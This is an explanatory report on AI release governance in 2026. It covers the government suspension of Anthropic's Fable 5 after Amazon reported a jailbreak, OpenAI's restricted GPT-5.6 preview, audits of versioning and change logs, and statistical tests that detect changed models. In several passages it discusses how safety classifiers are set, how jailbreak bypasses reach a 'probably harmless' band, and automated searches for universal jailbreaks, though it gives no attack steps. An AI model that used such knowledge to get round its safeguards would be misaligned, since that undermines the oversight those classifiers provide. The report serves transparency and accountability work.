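Anthropic tested whether the technique gave attackers anything new. It found that less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested could also write the same demonstration code, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models. Readers can't repeat the comparison from Anthropic's account because it doesn't reproduce the Amazon report, and the company had an interest in the result. If the comparison was fair, blocking foreigners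 from Fable 5 did not keep this ability from them, because they could get it from a Chinese model.

The comparison is weaker evidence of whether someone could have extended the technique to something worse. Anthropic's answer depends on how it sets its safety classifiers, which block clearly dangerous requests, requests that could serve either attack or defence, and a further band of requests that are probably harmless. An attacker who gets slightly past the classifiers should reach only that last band, which Anthropic had made wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Anthropic placed every reported bypass of Fable 5 in this band, or at worst slightly beyond it, and reported that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

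Officials still had some reason to act quickly. Anthropic describes the model behind Fable 5's safeguards as better at finding and exploiting flaws than all but the most skilled people. If the Amazon technique had been the first sign of a serious failure, attackers would have had access throughout two weeks of careful testing.

But the directive was poorly matched to that danger. A jailbreak works as well for an American criminal as for a foreign one, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from everyone else. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which was meant to run without those safeguards. It did not cover Mythos Preview, although Anthropic's system card for the new models shows Mythos 5 performing only modestly better than Mythos Preview on hacking tests.

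Anthropic complied but argued that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It said that applying the same standard to every developer would essentially halt new releases. The company does want officials to be able to block unsafe models, through a transparent legal process based on technical facts.

On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations. It lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 30, and Anthropic reopened Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day. As of June 30, Anthropic was still working with officials to extend Mythos 5 to the rest of its security partners in the US and abroad. Some of the defenders the restricted release was meant to help therefore waited longer than the first US organisations to regain access.

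An outsider would have had trouble judging the danger from these events. On June 12, a government order to shut off a model looked like strong evidence that the model was unsafe. By June 30, Anthropic was reporting that CAISI, part of the department that had imposed the controls, had tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If Anthropic described CAISI's view accurately, the department's own testers thought highly of the safeguards that had prompted the shutdown. The government had also helped test the old safeguards before launch.

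When the controls ended, Anthropic promised to give the government expanded early access to models that advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. It also promised to report significant jailbreaks and to share its threat reports before publishing them. Some of these commitments extend work that began before the suspension, so they do not show what, if anything, the government demanded in return for lifting the controls. Bove (2026) called the outcome a fragile truce in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

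The company is also drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft rates each technique by how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how much effort an attack would take, and how easily others could find it. On the first criterion, the Amazon technique would score close to zero if Anthropic's tests are right. A shared scale would have given the two sides specific criteria to argue about in June, though some of the companies drafting it develop models to which it would apply.

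### What changed when Fable 5 came back

When Fable 5 returned on July 1, it had an additional safety classifier, which Anthropic had trained to block the behaviour in the Amazon report. The classifier blocks that technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, as before. Anthropic acknowledged that the new classifier would also block more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

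Customers therefore got a service that behaved differently under the same name. Besides the announcement, users might have looked for the change in several records that Anthropic keeps, including the system card, the developers' release notes, separate *Release notes* for its apps, and a help page called *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

| Record | The suspension | The new classifier |
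|---|---|---|
| Model identifier | No change from `claude-fable-5` | No change |
| System card change log, as of July 22 | No entry | No entry |
| App release notes | Entries on June 12 and July 1 | Not mentioned, but the July entry links to a statement |
| Developer release notes | Entry on July 1 only | Not mentioned, but the entry links to the June 30 announcement |
| Help page | Not mentioned | Says that safeguards have changed since launch, with no date for this change |

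The identifier worked as Anthropic says it should, because its promise of fixed weights does not cover safety classifiers. Anthropic's versioning guide says the most likely cause of odd behaviour under a stable identifier is a change in the surrounding software. This helps developers guess what happened, but not when or which part changed.

The gap in the system card is harder to explain, because Anthropic had recorded a similar change in the same change log three weeks earlier. On June 11, it noted that it had replaced the hidden restriction on building advanced AI with one that users could see. On June 25, while both models were offline, it corrected the summary's description of alignment risk from "low" to "very low", to match the rest of the card. By July 22, it had added nothing about the July classifier. A reader who relied on the card would have assumed that its cybersecurity test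 results applied to the safeguards then in use.

Anthropic described the change in a public announcement, and both sets of release notes linked to a statement, so it was not a silent update. A customer who followed the developers' link on July 1 could learn why Anthropic had added a new classifier and that it would make more mistakes, but not how much more often it would interrupt ordinary work or how it performed against techniques other than Amazon's.

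Someone who looked into the model later would have found less information. Its reference page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5*, gives a single release date, June 9. A researcher who measured Fable 5's coding ability on June 11 and again on July 2 might have got a lower score the second time because of extra refusals. Through the API, a blocked request ends in a refusal unless the customer has set up another model to take over. The researcher could have counted the refusals, but would have needed the announcement to connect them to a new classifier.

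Anthropic has since dated at least one such change. According to its help page, it updated the biology classifier on August 6 in its own apps and developer platform, with other companies' cloud services to follow. For a while, customers could have used Fable 5 with different biology safeguards depending on where they bought it. The page also lists Opus 5 as the model that now answers blocked biology requests, replacing Opus 4.8, which answered them at launch.

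Willison (2026) published part of the system prompt for Claude Opus 5, which includes the dates when Anthropic suspended and restored the two models. Anthropic included the dates because these events happened after the model's training data ends, and users might ask about them.

### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI launched its GPT-5.6 models on June 26, the day the government cleared Mythos 5 for some US organisations. The models are Sol, the flagship, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities before the launch. At the government's request, it started with "a small group of trusted partners whose participation has been shared with the government".

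OpenAI did not publish the number of partners. The Next Web (2026) put it at about 20, and The Stack attributed the same figure to Bloomberg. More importantly, the accounts differ on the government's role. OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, while The Next Web reported that the government had individually approved the names. If OpenAI only passed on a list, it still chose its own customers, whereas individual approval gave officials a veto over which companies could use a commercial product. The executive order describes something in between, in which developers and officials choose partners together, but the agencies still had five weeks left to design that process.

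In its announcement, OpenAI attributes the limited launch to the government's request and to its own uncertainty about how people might combine the model with other tools. It cites that uncertainty as a reason for a phased release and stronger safeguards. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI would have held the model back without the request.

OpenAI's safety framework did not require the decision. The company reported that Sol had not crossed the framework's Critical threshold for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not produce a complete, working one by itself. In a separate test of exploit writing, it was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI had also used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one Nvidia A100 processor to search automatically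 for universal jailbreaks.

The public learned a fair amount about Sol before most people could use it, including from a system card published with the preview, but all of it came from OpenAI. The government did not publish what it had found or why it wanted a limited launch. The restriction to a small group of partners could have meant that Sol was as dangerous as Mythos, or that the government wanted more time because its review process was not ready.

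OpenAI accepted the arrangement but objected to it, saying that this kind of access process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and the people who defend computer systems. It called the preview a short-term step towards a repeatable process under the executive order.

The preview seems to have lasted about two weeks. According to OpenAI's release notes, Sol reached paying ChatGPT subscribers in July. By July 12, Willison was writing that Anthropic had again extended subscribers' access to Fable 5 because of competition from Sol. Two weeks is a short head start for defenders. If users take about nine weeks to install a patch, as in the release game, even a flaw that a partner fixed on the first day would still have been unpatched on most machines when the preview ended.

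### From the unpublished framework to the September accord

The agencies' 60 days ran out on August 1. On September 9, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), asked President Trump to publish the resulting framework. Its 28 signatories ranged from the left-leaning Center for American Progress to the free-market group Americans for Prosperity. They accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts for national security, but wanted it to disclose the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

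On September 29, companies signed a broader agreement with President Trump, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its commitments are voluntary, and "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as Arnold & Porter explained in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026). Reuters reported the first deadlines in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

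These deadlines concern how the companies manage risk, and they set no date or condition for releasing a particular model. They could matter to customers if the auditors, like the assessors already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, get enough access to compare the system that was tested with the one customers use. The companies are due to receive standards a month after they hire the auditors, and those standards will partly determine whether the auditors make that comparison and whether the public sees the result.

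### The case for and against government review

The best reason for government review is that officials know things developers don't. Intelligence agencies may know which flaws foreign hackers already use, or which systems would cause the most harm if they failed. Keeping the tests secret also prevents developers from training their models to pass them and attackers from using them as a guide.

Government testers have no product to sell, so their review could also correct for companies' commercial interests, which can favour releasing a model early or holding it back.

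Government reviewers also have their own interests. The NSA looks for flaws in foreign computer systems to spy on them, so it has a reason to want powerful hacking models early and to itself. The government can also use its power over releases as leverage in other disputes with a company. Independent review is most convincing when outsiders can see the rules the reviewers followed, but in June neither Anthropic nor its customers could tell which standard Fable 5 had failed.

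A government can keep its tests secret and still publish the rules on who must be tested, who judges the results and what happens after a failure. The coalition asks for roughly this in its letter, and the argument from classified knowledge is not a reason to refuse.

Because the criteria are unpublished, favouritism is also hard to detect, and a company left off a partner list has no way to show that it was treated unfairly. Early access to a strong model is commercially valuable, and the order lets officials help decide who gets it. ARI and the other signatories warn that a framework shared only with the largest companies could entrench those companies and disadvantage smaller and open-source developers. Anthropic has written that it worked closely with the government while officials developed the approach behind the order. That may have made the order more practical, but it also means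 that a company under review helped to shape the process. None of this proves that officials have favoured anyone.

Defenders bear some of the harm from delay. During the government's 30 days, a hospital or software maintainer has the same old model as an attacker, as under the embargo in the release game. The government can use the time to protect its own systems, and it could pass on fixes for flaws it finds through the clearinghouse. If it does neither, the month protects nobody outside government. US review also can't hold back foreign models. Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 only weeks after Fable 5 returned.

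How much these delays matter depends on how often officials find something that the developer missed. If they regularly catch dangerous failures, a month's delay is worth it. The three episodes provide no evidence on this, because the government has not published any findings from its reviews. Without revealing its tests, it could disclose whether it designated a model as covered, when it had access, whether it asked for limits on the launch, and whether the developer changed the model or its safeguards afterwards. The public knows about the request for a limited launch of GPT-5.6 because OpenAI chose to mention it.

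## Audits of version names, change logs and safety documents

The public learned that the government had asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6's launch, and that Anthropic had added a classifier to Fable 5, because the companies published those facts. Researchers use documentation audits to find out how much companies generally publish about their models. They ask the same questions about every company, such as whether it keeps a public change log, look for the answers in public material, and award points for what they find. This makes the results comparable, and other people can check the scores against the same pages. An audit can show that a company keeps a change log, but not that the log is complete.

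### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers from Stanford, Princeton and MIT have published the Foundation Model Transparency Index since 2023. Its 100 yes-or-no questions, worth one point each, cover topics from training data to a model's effects on the economy.

Two questions in the first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), concern updates. A company gets the point for a versioning protocol if it gives each version of its model its own identifier and guarantees that the model behind a fixed version number will not change. It may also offer a name that points to different versions over time, if it labels that name "latest" or "unstable". To get the point for a change log, the company has to describe each change to the model clearly enough for a technical reader.

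These standards are fairly demanding, but they apply to the model and not to the software around it. The definition of a change log also assumes that each change comes with a new version number. A company could install a stricter safety classifier under the same version number, leave it out of the log, and probably still get both points.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the newest edition, scored 13 companies. Two team members scored each answer separately. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 answers and settled the other 138 by discussion. The companies could then contest their scores.

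All 13 companies got the point for a change log, but Amazon, DeepSeek, Meta, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI disclosed no versioning protocol. Customers of those six can read that a model has changed but may still struggle to tell which version they are using. Companies averaged 69% on the eight questions about releases, compared with about 41% on the index overall and 15% on the properties of their training data. Some release points are easy to get because terms of use protect a company in court and change logs help its customers. Only seven companies disclosed the stages of a release, and only seven disclosed the level of risk at which they would hold a model back.

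The average transparency score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025. The first two figures are comparable because *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024) kept the questions and scoring thresholds of the first edition. The 2025 edition has 55 new questions, 36 revised ones and only nine unchanged, so some of the 17-point drop comes from a harder test. Fewer companies also took part. According to Stanford CRFM's own summary, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of the companies it contacted agreed to submit a report in 2024 and 30% in 2025. A few companies clearly disclosed less than before. For example, AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed how much computing it had used for training in 2024 but not in 2025.

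A company's score also depends on how much work it puts into the audit. When companies responded to their first scores in 2025, they gained almost 10 points on average, and AI21 Labs gained 19. They earned these points by clarifying or adding to their disclosures, which benefited the public because the team published them. But a low score can mean either that a company is secretive or that its staff didn't have time to complete a long questionnaire.

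### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall published a narrower audit in August 2026. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions about version names, change logs, differences between a company's chatbot and its API, the retirement of old models, the link between safety tests and the models customers use, the repeatability of answers, and support for outside monitoring. They applied it to nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 Labs. They also assessed seven hosts, such as Amazon's AWS Bedrock and Together AI, which run other companies' models, on four separate questions.

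| What the provider publishes or allows | Providers |
|---|---|
| Version numbers or dates in its API model names | 9 of 9 |
| A public change log | 8 of 9 |
| Numerical results of safety tests | 7 of 9 |
| A documented way to stay on one exact version | 5 of 9 |
| Changes in the behaviour of existing models | 3 of 9 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| Change log entries that flag safety-relevant changes | 2 of 9 |
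| The exact snapshot that it tested for safety | 1 of 9 |
| A way for outsiders to tie a safety evaluation to the served system | 0 of 9 |

The average score was 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. Abraham and Bucknall write that "four of nine" providers document changes in behaviour but record three in the score beside that text, so the count is uncertain. Most of the change logs cover new models and prices, but on either count at least half of them don't explain changes in an existing model's behaviour. The Transparency Index gives a full point even to a log that omits these changes.

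One person did all the scoring and recorded the source, date and exact passage behind each score, more than 270 pieces of evidence in all. The co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not score the companies independently. Where no provider met a criterion, they searched documentation, archived pages and software references for a counterexample, which makes the zero in the last row fairly convincing.

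Small differences between companies are less reliable. The two raters on the Transparency Index disagreed on about one answer in ten. If a second rater had disagreed as often on the Scorecard, about 27 of its 257 applicable scores would have been in dispute, so OpenAI's one-point lead over Cohere means little. Cohere is slightly ahead as a percentage, because two questions did not apply to it.

Meta received a low score, but its hosted API was in preview or behind a waiting list for parts of the study, which limited what the rater could check. The Scorecard also covers only hosted services, so it does not count the published weights of Meta's Llama models. Anyone who needs an unchanging copy of Llama 4 can download one.

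### Tracing a safety result to a model

Abraham and Bucknall looked for a chain of custody in the latest safety document from each of the nine providers. They checked whether each document identified the exact model tested, whether customers could still call that model through the API, and whether the document described the tests in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. They found no complete chain at any provider.

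The safety documents are often substantial. Six of the nine companies compare a new version's safety results with an older version's. But readers can't connect the results to the model that answers their requests.

OpenAI documented GPT-5 thoroughly but did not specify in the system card which snapshot of the model produced the safety scores. The card runs to about forty pages and gives scores by category for several variants. OpenAI calls the systems it tested `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`, which are labels for product lines that it updates over time, though API customers can request a dated snapshot, `gpt-5-2025-08-07`.

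The card doesn't name the snapshot OpenAI tested, so an auditor who gets lower safety scores from the dated snapshot can't rule out that OpenAI tested a different one. The auditor also can't tell which acceptable-use rules applied during OpenAI's tests, because OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service and not a particular version. None of the nine companies ties its policies to versions.

Anthropic came closest to showing that the model it evaluated is the one customers use. It states in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. But some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, as in the Mythos Preview card. An API can return a model's name with each answer, but the company supplies that name, and no provider offers a public way to check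 that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind it match those in the evaluation.

Chatbot users get even less information. Seven of the nine providers run both a chatbot and an API, and none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. Only Mistral records chatbot updates in its developer change log.

The same model can also differ from one host to another. By default, Microsoft's Azure service adds content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not have. Together AI states the numerical precision at which it runs OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, but Groq, which serves the same weights, does not. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon planned to keep serving it for another 143 days. A retirement notice or safety test result may therefore not apply to the service a customer uses.

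### Names that move to new models

Abraham and Bucknall's clearest example of a moving name is `deepseek-chat`, which readers can follow in DeepSeek's *Change Log* through ten releases between May 2024 and December 2025.

| Date | Model behind `deepseek-chat` | Main change in the log |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | Better at following instructions |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | Better reasoning and role-play |
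| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | Merged with the coding model |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Better mathematics and coding |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | No description, only links |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | Better reasoning, web design and Chinese writing |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | One model with two modes, with and without visible reasoning |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English |
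| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | No description, only a link |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | No description, only a link |

DeepSeek announced each of these updates with a date, but the name alone doesn't identify the model. A researcher who reports testing `deepseek-chat` in September 2025 could have tested any of three models, two of them released a week apart. None of the ten entries mentions a safety test, though some link to longer announcements. Logs can also contain mistakes. In January 2025, DeepSeek introduced `deepseek-reasoner` as the name for its new model R1, then told developers in the next sentence to use that name for V3.

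In April 2026 DeepSeek switched `deepseek-chat` to another model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name in July. It now asks developers to use newer names, but it changes the models behind those too. It has used `deepseek-v4-flash` for three models. The name first referred to a preview, and on July 31 DeepSeek gave it to a model with the same design but new final training. On September 10 DeepSeek retired that model and temporarily sent requests to V4.1 Flash, which has a different design and can process images. All nine providers offer names with version numbers, but a version number doesn't guarantee that the model will stay the same.

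In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) examined the documentation and contracts of five model providers and one host in October 2026. Google had announced in its change log on October 8 that requests for `gemini-3.7-flash` now went to `gemini-3.8-flash`. A company that had tested the older model for bias in September and kept requesting it by name would have been using a model it had never tested, and would have learned of the change only from Google's website.

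Other aliases move to a new snapshot on a date that customers can't determine. In 2025 Anthropic told customers in its *Models overview* that it typically moved an alias within a week of a new snapshot's release. Anyone testing through an alias during that week could have reached either version. A public list of which snapshot each alias points to, with dates for each change, would help, but only two of the nine providers on the Scorecard publish even a current list.

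Customers who choose a fixed snapshot avoid this problem until the company retires that snapshot. The notice periods in the documents Facchini examined ranged from none to six months. In the two cases where Facchini could compare stated and actual notice, the company gave less than it had promised. Mistral gave three months' notice for `mistral-large-2411` instead of six. OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would shut down `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` three months later, although its documentation sets a six-month notice period for such models. OpenAI allows itself a shorter period for safety or legal reasons but didn't give a reason in this case.

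Customers probably have little recourse when a model changes. Facchini found no public contract that guaranteed a stable model or a fixed period of notice, and companies can edit their documentation whenever they like. Large customers may have negotiated better terms privately. Facchini was the only person who classified passages in these documents, with help from a language model, so a second reader might classify some differently.

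A fixed snapshot can also give different answers over time. OpenAI tells customers that it changes its infrastructure configuration a few times a year and that this can affect a model's output. Facchini found that companies give dates when they retire or redirect a model, but rarely when they change how they run it. A researcher whose results shift under a fixed model name may therefore find only a general warning about such changes and be unable to tell whether one happened that month.

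### What a content hash can prove

Replicate, one of the seven hosts on the Scorecard, has the strongest way of naming versions that Abraham and Bucknall found. It identifies each deployment by a content hash of its files, so changing a file produces a new hash. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so a researcher who records the hash with a test result can request the same version later.

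Abraham and Bucknall conclude that an evaluator can use the hash to verify that the model is bit-for-bit identical to the one they tested. This is a big improvement on a date, which a company can attach to any model, but the evaluator still has to trust Replicate, because customers can see the hash and the answers but not which files the computer loads. Replicate's hashes earned it no extra credit on the Scorecard, where it got three points out of four, the same as five other hosts without them.

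A closed model raises harder problems. The makers of Larch 2 could put a hash of its weights in the system card and return the same hash with every answer, but outsiders could not recalculate it because the weights are secret. A dishonest company could keep returning the old hash after changing the model. Even an honest company's hash would cover only the weights and, like Anthropic's promise of fixed weights, would leave out the software around the model. The hash would not have changed when a new system prompt and a stricter classifier changed Larch 2's answer about ibuprofen.

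The company could also publish hashes of its prompts, classifiers and routing rules. Outsiders would then see that something had changed, and when, but not what had changed or whether it mattered. If the company were testing different prompts on different groups of users, several hashes would be correct at once.

Hashes would be most useful combined with inside access. An assessor from METR, working inside Anthropic, could calculate the hash of the model on the company's servers, compare it with one in the system card, and announce whether they matched without revealing anything about the weights. The public would have to trust METR, but would no longer have to take Anthropic's word alone.

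### Open weights and poor labels

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can keep the file and use its hash to confirm which version they have, but the hash doesn't describe what is in the file. In *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues (2024) studied 52,227 language models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them. They found 148 ways of naming models, and about 41% of changes to weight files appeared neither in the model's name nor in its documentation.

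Makers of ordinary software often follow a convention called semantic versioning, in which a major version change, such as 1.4 to 2.0, may break existing programs, while a minor one, such as 1.4 to 1.5, should not. Hugging Face has no such rule. Ajibode and colleagues found that major versions there involved more changes than minor ones, an average of 31 compared with 10, but that the kinds of change did not differ significantly. They suspect that many people pick the numbers arbitrarily. Only 15.6% of the releases included information about the training data, and only 17% of modified models had names showing how the original had been altered, for instance by compression.

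The 2024 study's 52,227 models derive from 299 originals, so most are other people's adaptations, and the figures don't describe how large developers label their own releases. Among large developers, the five companies with open-weight flagship models scored higher on average on the 2025 Transparency Index than the eight with closed ones, but Stanford CRFM points out that Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Someone with a copy of DeepSeek's weights can test them as often as they like, which is more useful for many purposes than a good system card, but the weights don't show which safety tests DeepSeek ran.

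### Terms that restrict testing

If a company's documents leave gaps, outsiders can try to fill them by testing the service, including with statistical methods that detect changes. Some companies' terms of service make this legally risky. Abraham and Bucknall counted six of the nine providers as restricting benchmarking, which means measuring a model with standard tests. Cohere bans it outright. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI forbid customers to use their services to build competing products, and the wording could plausibly cover benchmarking too. Among the hosts, Together AI prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms.

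Grouping these clauses together makes the restrictions look more uniform than they are. A university researcher who measures how often GPT-5 refuses medical questions is not obviously building a rival to it. Facchini tested models from four of the six companies and published the results. The risk is greater for a competitor's employees. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its API in July 2025 under a clause on competing products, and benchmarking was one of Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports that Abraham and Bucknall cite. Rival companies are among the outsiders best able to notice a change in a model, so losing their tests matters even if academics can continue testing.

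Of the seven providers that publish numerical safety results, only Meta and AI21 Labs allow benchmarking by the Scorecard's standard, and they have the two lowest totals. Cohere, which has the highest percentage score, is the one that explicitly bans it. Because the total adds up points for many kinds of disclosure, a company can earn points for publishing claims even if its terms discourage people from checking them.

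Neither audit measures how a company behaves internally. A provider with a poor score may keep excellent private records of every change and repeat its safety tests each time, and one with a good score may leave important changes out of a tidy public log. Abraham and Bucknall describe a low score as a lack of disclosure, not evidence of misconduct. Their zero for chain of custody is still informative, because it measures whether outsiders can check the link, which private records don't let them do.

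### Why companies leave things out

One plausible reason companies publish so little about updates is security, since a precise description of what a new classifier blocks could help people get around it. Wan and colleagues looked at a related worry, that describing how a company protects its weights would help thieves. They think a general description reduces security little or not at all, and note that Anthropic and Google both gave one, though they cite security as a reason for not answering other questions. A change log entry can be just as general. When Anthropic announced Fable 5's new classifier, it told customers to expect more refusals without revealing the classifier's rules.

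Companies also worry about competitors and lawsuits. Wan and colleagues suggest that developers treat their computing infrastructure as a competitive advantage, keep quiet about training data because of copyright cases, and report less on risks than on abilities because admitting a risk could be used against them in court. The same fears could apply to updates. A company that routes some requests to a cheaper model might not want rivals to know how it saves money, or customers to know that it does. Together AI does publish some of these details, but it has less to hide because its competitors host the same open models.

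The third problem is the work involved. One company declined to take part in the 2025 Index because its staff were too busy to prepare a report. Abraham and Bucknall, who propose rules on which changes companies should have to disclose, expect providers to object to the cost, to closer scrutiny from auditors, and to losing the freedom that silent updates give them. The objection about cost is reasonable for small adjustments. A log of every change to a router would take effort to maintain, and customers would struggle to find the few entries that affect them.

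These reasons are much weaker for the GPT-5 card, which doesn't say which dated snapshot its safety results came from. OpenAI had already published the snapshot's name for its API customers, so adding it to the card would have taken one line and revealed no secret. If OpenAI had tested several snapshots, it could have listed them. The main drawback for OpenAI would have been that outsiders could hold it to its results more easily.

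## Measurements of running services: detecting changes from outside

When a company's documents don't show whether the model it serves is the one it tested, outsiders can still measure the service. They send a set of prompts, record the answers, and send the same prompts again months later. If they have their own copy of the model, they can instead compare its answers with the service's on the same day. Models choose words partly at random, so even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same prompt. Outsiders therefore use a statistical test to judge whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source.

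### A worked example

Suppose a researcher asks Larch 2 the same yes-or-no question 200 times in June and 200 times in September. It answers yes 140 times in June (70%) and 120 times in September (60%). If the model has not changed, the best estimate of its true rate is the combined one, 65%, and the typical random gap between two such samples is:

√(0.65 × 0.35 × (1/200 + 1/200)) ≈ 0.048

The observed gap of 0.10 is about 2.1 times its standard error. This ratio, called z, corresponds to a p-value of about 0.04, which means an unchanged model would produce a gap at least this big about 4% of the time. That is below the usual 5% threshold, so the researcher concludes that the model has changed.

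But a researcher who tracks 50 such prompts should expect two or three of them to pass the 5% standard by chance, and has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm. The simplest correction divides 0.05 by the number of prompts, which gives a threshold of 0.001, and the Larch 2 result is far from meeting it. The same ten-point gap would pass only with about 500 answers per prompt on each date, or 25,000 on each date for all 50 prompts. Much recent research tries to get more information from fewer answers.

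### GPT-4 and the prime numbers

In the best-known experiment of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks such as writing code and recognising prime numbers. The first version of the paper reported that GPT-4 correctly labelled 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, a result repeated in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

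All 500 numbers were prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would have got a perfect score. A critique called *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* repeated the test with 500 composite (non-prime) numbers. The March version of GPT-4 called almost everything prime, and the June version called almost everything composite. GPT-3.5 switched the other way. The critics concluded that all four versions were mostly guessing. Even when a model listed the divisors it should try, it usually didn't do the divisions.

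Chen and colleagues then added 500 composites of their own. In the revised paper, GPT-4's accuracy falls from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rises from 49.6% to 76.2%. The June version of GPT-4 called 98.7% of the numbers composite, so its score is hardly better than guessing. The March version scored well above chance, but probably in large part because many of the questions were easy. Chen and colleagues drew their composites at random from 1,000 to 20,000, and more than half of the composites in that range are even. The critics, by contrast, had used only composites with no factor below 30.

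The critique distinguishes a model's capability (what it can do) from its behaviour (what it does with a given prompt). The behaviour had certainly changed. In March, GPT-4 worked through the problem when asked to think step by step, and its answers averaged 638 characters. In June, it ignored the instruction, and its answers averaged four characters. The code results have a similar explanation, because Chen and colleagues counted a program as a failure if the model put any extra text around it, even if the code was correct.

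The critics were right that the study did not show a loss of ability, but a customer's software that expected bare code could still have stopped working in June. The study also didn't uncover a silent update, because OpenAI offered the two versions as separate, dated snapshots.

Facchini came closer to testing for one by sending 5,400 requests to `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` in September 2025 and again a year later. Each request asked the model to decide whether to invest in a startup, and only the founder's name and university varied. The model favoured founders from elite universities both times, but the preference was about a fifth smaller the second time, and the overall pattern of bias was significantly different. Facchini did not record the model name that the API returned in 2025, so the evidence that both runs reached the same snapshot is incomplete. Even if they did, OpenAI could have kept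 the same weights and changed its hardware, filters or default settings.

### Comparing a host with a reference copy

Open-weight models allow a stricter experiment because anyone with enough computing power can run the original model and compare it with the version a host serves. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a method for this comparison that needs only the text of the models' answers.

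The auditor collects about ten answers to each of 20 to 25 prompts from the service, and the same number from the reference copy. The method compares the answers to each prompt in pairs, counting the positions at which both have the same character or token (a word or piece of a word). It then calculates a distance:

distance = average match within the reference + average match within the service − 2 × average match between them

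If the service runs the same model, its answers resemble the reference answers as much as they resemble each other, and the distance is close to zero. To see how large a distance chance alone could produce, the auditor can shuffle all the answers into two random groups, recalculate the distance, and repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the original one. Because this is one test for the whole set of prompts, the auditor doesn't need to correct for 25 separate tests.

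In simulations, the test detected a typical alteration, such as compressing the weights or adding a hidden watermark to the text, 77.4% of the time. It was much less likely to detect a mild reduction in numerical precision, from 32 bits to 16.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (a model as served by one host) for four of Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. If all 31 had served the published weights, the test would have produced fewer than one false alarm on average at the threshold they chose. Each audit cost at most a dollar.

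All four of Perplexity's endpoints failed. In one of the paper's examples, the models had to continue a text about a book of interviews with horror film-makers. Three answers from Perplexity all gave the publisher as St. Martin's Press and the year as 1988, while answers from Meta's model varied in both. By the paper's measure, Perplexity's Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The code is public, so others can repeat the audit.

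A failed test doesn't prove that a host swapped the model, because differences in serving software can also cause a failure, as Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* They could not get any hosted service to reproduce their local copy's answers exactly across 100 prompts, even with randomness turned off.

Cai and colleagues mainly studied hosts that cheat, for instance by charging for a large model and serving a compressed one. Most text-based checks failed to catch this:

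- Classifiers that can tell different models apart by their style did no better than a coin toss at telling a compressed model from the original.
- Asking a model what it is revealed its family at best, and a system prompt could make it give the wrong name.
- On a general-knowledge benchmark, Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% and its compressed version 77.8%.
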